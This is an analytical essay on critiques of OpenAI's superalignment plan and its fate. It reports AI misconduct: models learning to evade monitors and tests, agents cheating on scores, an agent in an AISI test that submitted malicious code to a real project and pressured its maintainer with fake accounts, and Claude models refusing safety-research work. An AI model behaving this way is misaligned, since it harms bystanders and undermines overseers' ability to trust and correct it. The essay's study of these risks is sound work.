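Carlsmith's optimism also depends on the AI not trying to sabotage the research. People who review a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague is honest, but they may not have good reason to think this of an AI. One reader of the essay raised a problem that would remain even if the AI were honest. A person can usually check whether a gap that the AI points out in an argument is real, but has nothing to check when the AI reports no gaps. Carlsmith replied that, without sabotage, this was much like the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in any other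 science, which companies have strong commercial reasons to solve.

### Would tests teach a system to hide?

Mowshowitz also objected to OpenAI's automated searches for problems in a model's behaviour and internals. He argued that developers who act on the findings select against only the problems they can detect. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model. Eighty are sound, 18 have flaws that its tests can detect, and two have flaws that they can't. If it discards the 18, the share of flawed versions falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the tests can't detect any of the flaws that remain. If the company then trains new versions to pass the same tests, it rewards hidden flaws as much as good behaviour.

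Leike answered that this depends on how much selection pressure developers apply. Researchers had tuned image-recognition models against the same public test, ImageNet, for years. Some information about the test had leaked into the models, but the test remained useful. He thought a company would leak a lot of information if it trained a new model every day and kept whatever settings pleased its interpretability researchers. If it submitted one model a week and learned only whether the model had passed, it would leak at most one bit a week, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. Ten such answers could single out at most one option among 1,024 (2¹⁰).

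The limit holds only if developers learn nothing beyond the verdict. To fix a failure, they need to know something about its cause, though Leike thought they could investigate without leaking much. Mowshowitz had himself argued that the more precisely developers respond to what they find, the more they teach a system to evade them. Researchers have since found that models trained against a monitor can learn to misbehave in ways it misses. Leike's rationing therefore looks like good practice, but commercial pressure to fix problems quickly works against it.

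### Planted flaws and recognised tests

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's adversarial tests, which used planted flaws, were aimed at the wrong threat. He wanted to catch unplanned flaws, in unexpected forms, in systems smarter than their supervisors. He thought an automated researcher would become superhuman at spotting problems that resembled past ones but stay worse than people at noticing that something was a bit off. Leike asked whether he would at least agree that AI should be good at finding the kinds of problems it had learned to plant, and said that evidence would come soon.

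In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the systems that score chatbots' answers. Four teams who weren't told the objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. This answers part of Mowshowitz's objection, because the teams didn't know what to look for. But people had still chosen the flaw, and the model wasn't smarter than its auditors. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) has a similar limit, because the saboteur was overt.

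Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also looked for flaws that nobody had planted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. This is reassuring about the four models, unless they behaved well only because they recognised the test.

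Mowshowitz had warned in 2023 that a system might do that, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Souly and Kirk's team works, has since encountered it. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts in its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. It knew of no resulting harm, and was uncertain how far the model had realised that its targets were real.

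AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, so confusion about the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved in general or only when they suspect a test. Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with a new version of its auditing tool Petri, but they would need to keep doing so as models get better at recognizing them.

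### GPT-5 as a measure of progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, asked Leike in 2023 how he would know if the team was failing. Leike said he would track progress on each part of the research, watch how fast AI was developing, and see how well aligning GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz thought it would be "fatal" to measure progress on superintelligence by the alignment of current models. A technique might work on GPT-5 and fail on something smarter, or fail on GPT-5 because the model wasn't capable enough for it. His example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique its own answers against written principles. He expected it to work only while a model was smart enough to follow the procedure but not smart enough to get around it.

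Leike agreed that a better-aligned GPT-5 wouldn't mean that superintelligence alignment was solved, but argued that any technique meant for an automated researcher would have to start working on some earlier model, and that GPT-5 was a good candidate. This is a reasonable defence of GPT-5 as an early check, because failure would have been informative, although success would have been much weaker evidence.

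When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3. By Leike's standard this was progress. But OpenAI got these figures by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This method works only if the important reasoning appears there.

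It is becoming less certain that people could tell whether a system was sound. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on some of the team's tools, which translate that activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

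## How does his critique compare with those of other critics?

Many people objected to OpenAI's plan when it came out, mostly on Twitter. Mowshowitz's essay quotes them at length and responds to each. He shared most of their doubts but usually expressed them more mildly, and he rejected one argument outright.

### Is it capabilities research?

Several critics thought OpenAI was proposing capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, under another name. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, asked how building an automated alignment researcher differed from building AGI. She wanted OpenAI to work directly on the plan's training, validation and testing methods instead. Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, joked that OpenAI's answer to the danger of more capable AI was to build it faster, though he added that the approach wasn't bad. Leahy described the plan as muddling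 towards one AGI and asking it to align the next. He conceded that a clever enough plan of this kind might work, but nothing in OpenAI's plan made him hopeful.

Mowshowitz shared this worry. He wrote that the project might be "capabilities in disguise", whatever OpenAI intended, because an AI that could do alignment research at a human level could also do capabilities research at that level.

Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who works on AI risk, had already made this objection to the alignment plan OpenAI published in 2022. He argued that an assistant good at alignment research would be good at AI research in general, and that an unaligned AGI is easier to build than an aligned one. Suppose AGI is five years away and a solution to alignment is ten. An assistant that doubles the speed of both kinds of research would bring AGI in two and a half years and the solution in five. AGI would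 still come first, and people would have half as long for anything AI can't speed up, such as passing laws.

Leike's main answer was that automated machine learning research would come anyway and that his team wasn't building it. His 2022 essay also argued that AI progress had depended mostly on computing power. The computing power used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, while research had doubled efficiency only every 16 months. At those rates, computing power grows roughly 26-fold in the time research takes to double efficiency, so faster research might matter less than critics feared. Leike didn't put much weight on this, because the trend might not last. Mowshowitz found some hope in it, but thought that once an AI could do human-level research, even a tenfold gain in efficiency would be frightening.

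Mowshowitz dismissed the claim that automated research would come anyway. If people will use automated researchers to make AI more capable as soon as they can, he wrote, that is a reason for "deep pessimism". Ladish thought using automated research assistants for alignment was sensible once they existed, but complained that Leike hadn't explained why speeding up AI was acceptable.

Leike also expected self-interest to help fund alignment research, because everyone developing AGI wants it to be aligned with them. Mowshowitz replied that this overlooks an externality, meaning harm to people outside the decision. An AI company's owners and employees might number 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. If its AI succeeds, they get a large share of the rewards, including those of being first, but if it kills everyone, they are only one in a million of the dead. Mowshowitz concluded that self-interest would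 leave alignment research underfunded by many orders of magnitude.

The argument is right about the direction of the error but may exaggerate its size. A chief executive who saw a 10% chance of being killed by the company's AI would have a strong selfish reason to spend heavily on alignment. That reason is much weaker when the risk is small. Some people would accept a 0.1% chance of death for a fortune, but a 0.1% chance of killing everyone means 8 million expected deaths.

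OpenAI has since made automated research an explicit goal. In October 2025, Altman said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first target, as Chen (2026) reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The full report, which Ammon News (2026) reprinted, gives OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that AI agents are speeding up experiments across OpenAI's research teams.

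Leike was therefore right that automated research would arrive without his team, which OpenAI had closed more than two years before it announced the intern. But this defends the team better than the company, because OpenAI was one of the companies working to automate research. Altman called the two targets the "core thrust" of its research programme. Belrose and the others were right that the technology is general, since OpenAI's definition of the intern does not limit it to alignment. Ladish's objection is harder to settle, because it depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research.

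Mowshowitz rejected a stronger version of the argument, which came from Simeon, another critic he quoted. Simeon thought that progress on alignment was limited by "the last few bits of intelligence", because people had worked on it for ten years and still had no idea how to do it. Simeon saw capabilities advancing quickly without that much intelligence, and therefore expected AI to speed them up long before it was clever enough to help with alignment. Simeon also thought nobody could persuade the whole world to wait.

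Mowshowitz saw little evidence for this. Only a few hundred people worked on alignment, most of the easy ideas were untested, and nobody had given the field industrial-scale compute. Anthropic's later experiments support him on problems with a measurable score, where AI agents made rapid progress, mostly through cheap trial and error. Simeon may still be right about the parts of alignment that nobody knows how to measure.

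### Must control come first?

Leahy made a more basic objection in an interview with Reuters. He said the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety, so people had to solve alignment before building one because otherwise "by default you won't control it".

Leike answered that alignment isn't binary. He wrote that making a roughly human-level AI aligned enough to work on the alignment problem is much easier than solving the problem once and for all. Leahy called this "a sensible point" and said his concern was now whether OpenAI could stop at human level. Mowshowitz shared Leahy's concern, and also doubted that anyone yet knew how to align even a human-level system well enough for alignment work.

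Leike's answer has held up for the systems built so far. Anthropic's agents cheated on their scores and still found better methods than the human researchers had, so an AI can do useful alignment work without being fully aligned. But people could catch the cheating and throw out the results, whereas Leahy was worried about an AI that its developers couldn't stop.

Leahy also said it was "common knowledge" that the plan wouldn't work. Ngo, the OpenAI researcher, objected that most machine learning researchers didn't think misalignment would be a problem, so they wouldn't expect the plan to fail because of it. Mowshowitz found that bizarre and cited a survey in which 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and only 4% said it wasn't real. Ngo later explained that he had meant an existential problem, and Mowshowitz accepted this. Leahy said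 that by "common knowledge" he had meant something closer to common sense.

### Does the plan skip the hard parts?

Habryka thought the plan looked little better than "let's hope the AI figures it out". Alex Lawsen, who thought it was close to ideal for such a short text, asked what would have reassured him. Habryka wanted OpenAI to admit that it would be extremely hard to tell whether the team had succeeded, and that AI might become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. But he doubted that any short post could have satisfied him, because he thought the hardest parts of alignment are those that people are still too confused about to describe. He asked what Einstein could have written in a blog post before working out relativity.

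Mowshowitz agreed that the plan didn't model the hard parts, but he was more relaxed about starting with easier ones, as long as people didn't fool themselves about what they had solved. He also thought that a new project could benefit from underestimating its task, as many start-ups do, if it adjusted properly and took the problem seriously. Habryka was less forgiving because he thought an overly cautious OpenAI would be tolerable, but an overly optimistic one could get everyone killed.

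They also differed over the compute pledge, which Habryka had called weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Ladish thought it was a strong signal, as long as the team really worked on superintelligence and didn't just relabel RLHF. Mowshowitz agreed with Ladish, on the same condition. He thought it would be perverse to avoid research because it was commercially useful, but he shared Habryka's fear that a company would favour such work whether or not it was the best research. Fortune's sources said the team never received the promised compute, so this fear was never properly tested. The missing compute did justify Habryka's caution about the signal, though not for the commercial reason he gave.

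John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, came closest to Mowshowitz's view. He wrote that the essay was basically identical to what he would have said, and added it to a series of LessWrong posts about why popular alignment plans fail. His own contribution, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. On a flat sheet, no more than two lines can be mutually perpendicular, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to understand the expert's objections.

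Wentworth argued that people who hand alignment research to an AI might misunderstand a good answer or accept a bad one that looked right. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal, and the model predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, which their boss takes as a reason to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the model never assessed the proposal. Trial and error can't fix this, because people don't try again when they think they have succeeded.

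Mowshowitz's argument about evaluation was mainly about an AI that hides its flaws where people can't check, while in Wentworth's argument, a client can fail even when the expert is honest. Wentworth's remedy was for people themselves to learn more about aligning superintelligence, and he thought even partial knowledge would help.

A reviewer on LessWrong replied that Wentworth had neglected the main source of hope, which was the principle Leike relied on that checking an idea is easier than coming up with one. But the reviewer agreed that a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and get reckless advice back.

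Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, offered a fuller answer in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He proposed that developers judge how an AI investigates a question and not whether they like its conclusion:

1. Developers give agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.
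2. The graders reward agents for responding well to evidence and identifying important uncertainties.
3. Developers test the agents on things they haven't seen. They might, for example, train them only on data up to 2020 and check whether they can discover the main results of later research.
4. If the agents reach better conclusions than people do, developers ask a group of them to debate questions such as whether to release a new model, and defer to the answer.

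Clymer compared the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide the stone but don't place it on the target. This is an answer to Wentworth, because a client who can't judge the result may still recognise careful work, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's objection. Clymer wrote that the method fails if agents are badly misaligned from the start, since an agent that wants approval can imitate truth-seeking for as long as people are checking. The test on later research is also limited to discoveries that people have already recognised as correct.

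Commenters on Clymer's post disagreed about how much of this trust people need. One thought that AI with no interesting ideas of its own could still make safety research five to ten times faster by doing week-long programming and training tasks cheaply. Another replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times faster. Simeon and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether alignment consists mostly of such tasks.

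### Can anyone solve alignment once?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of solving alignment, let alone in four years. He wrote that engineers made turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continuous refinement, not by solving safety in one go. Mowshowitz agreed that alignment has no single well-defined solution and that four years was extremely ambitious.

Mowshowitz rejected LeCun's alternative, which he described as waiting for a dangerous system, refining it then, and trusting that nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. The turbojet comparison fails because investigators can study a failed engine and improve the next one, but after a superintelligence takes control there may be nobody left to do so. LeCun also somewhat overstated OpenAI's claim. The company had promised to solve the "core technical challenges" and to align stronger systems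 iteratively, which allows for the refinement LeCun wanted.

Ajeya Cotra, who then studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, agreed with LeCun that no single solution exists but found this more worrying than he did. She thought people would have to keep avoiding catastrophe as they built ever more powerful systems, which would take policy as well as engineering. Even an AI that tried its best to do what its designers intended could cause a catastrophe if those designers, or someone who stole it, used it to do harm.

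Mowshowitz had been making a similar point, that alignment is necessary for very capable systems but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. He thought that people, Cotra included, put too much emphasis on bad actors. He argued that a world full of powerful AI could produce terrible results without bad people, just as markets can produce good results without good people. For example, competing companies might each hand more decisions to AI just to keep up, until people had little control left. He strongly endorsed Cotra's conclusion that people should prepare for a time when AI makes all the decisions, because progress might be too fast to take things step by step.

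### What critics asked of OpenAI

Miller's demand for a binding promise to stop capabilities research would have required the largest sacrifice from OpenAI, while the admission of difficulty that Habryka wanted would have required almost none. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, first called the announcement "awesome" and said it was more than any competitor was doing. Later that month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* (2023), he argued for stopping sooner.

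Mowshowitz mostly asked OpenAI to disclose more. He wanted it to publish a list of all the reasons its approach would fail, as its own version of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons why AGI would probably kill everyone. He asked it to admit that the first step looked like building an AGI, and to explain how it would avoid being fooled into thinking it had succeeded. He also wanted it to describe what the final result had to look like and explain why anyone should expect it to be possible.

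One item on his list would have required a significant concession from OpenAI. He wanted it either to explain how it would keep the project from turning into capabilities research, or to say clearly that it would have to limit capabilities work soon if the project didn't "provably work". This is close to Miller's demand, which Mowshowitz feared would tempt OpenAI to declare success too early. His version partly guards against that because OpenAI would have to prove success, and outsiders could check the proof against a published list of likely failures.

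### A bet on NO

Mowshowitz also bet on Manifold, a site where people wager play money on future events, in a market on whether the team would succeed by its own judgment. He put 25 units of the site's currency on NO, which lowered the market's estimated chance of success by one percentage point, to about 15%. He wrote that a real 15% chance would be "amazingly great" if the other 85% consisted of failures that people learned from.

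Mowshowitz worried that the team would fail without knowing it. Since the market depended on the team's own verdict, it would also pay out on YES if the team wrongly believed it had succeeded. Suppose the price of 15% was accurate but the chance of real success was only 5%. There would then be a 10% chance of false success, twice the chance of real success. Mowshowitz called his NO "in large part a bet on the superalignment team" because he was betting that its members wouldn't fool themselves. He would have accepted a 0.1% chance of success if, in all other cases, everyone knew that the project had failed and had found many ways not to align an AGI. OpenAI could still hold back from building a superintelligence if it admitted failure, but it would go ahead if it wrongly believed it had succeeded.

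OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before it could deliver the verdict expected of it. Two related Manifold markets closed that month, and both resolved NO. One was *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* The other, on which Mowshowitz had bet YES, was *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* A YES required an advance about as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been for deep learning. The market's rules required a NO if the team dissolved first, so Mowshowitz lost the bet before the research had run its full time.

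Forecasters no longer expect OpenAI to announce success on schedule. By June 2026, 218 people had made forecasts on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, and they put the chance of an announcement, true or false, by the deadline of 30 June 2027 at 1%.

They may not get an admission of failure either. In July 2025, the 24 traders in Manifold's market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* put the chance of such an admission after 2027 at 23%. Two months later, Manifold's market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, which covers statements made before 2030, stood at 21%. These are small markets, but if both prices were right, there was at least a 56% chance that OpenAI would make neither statement.
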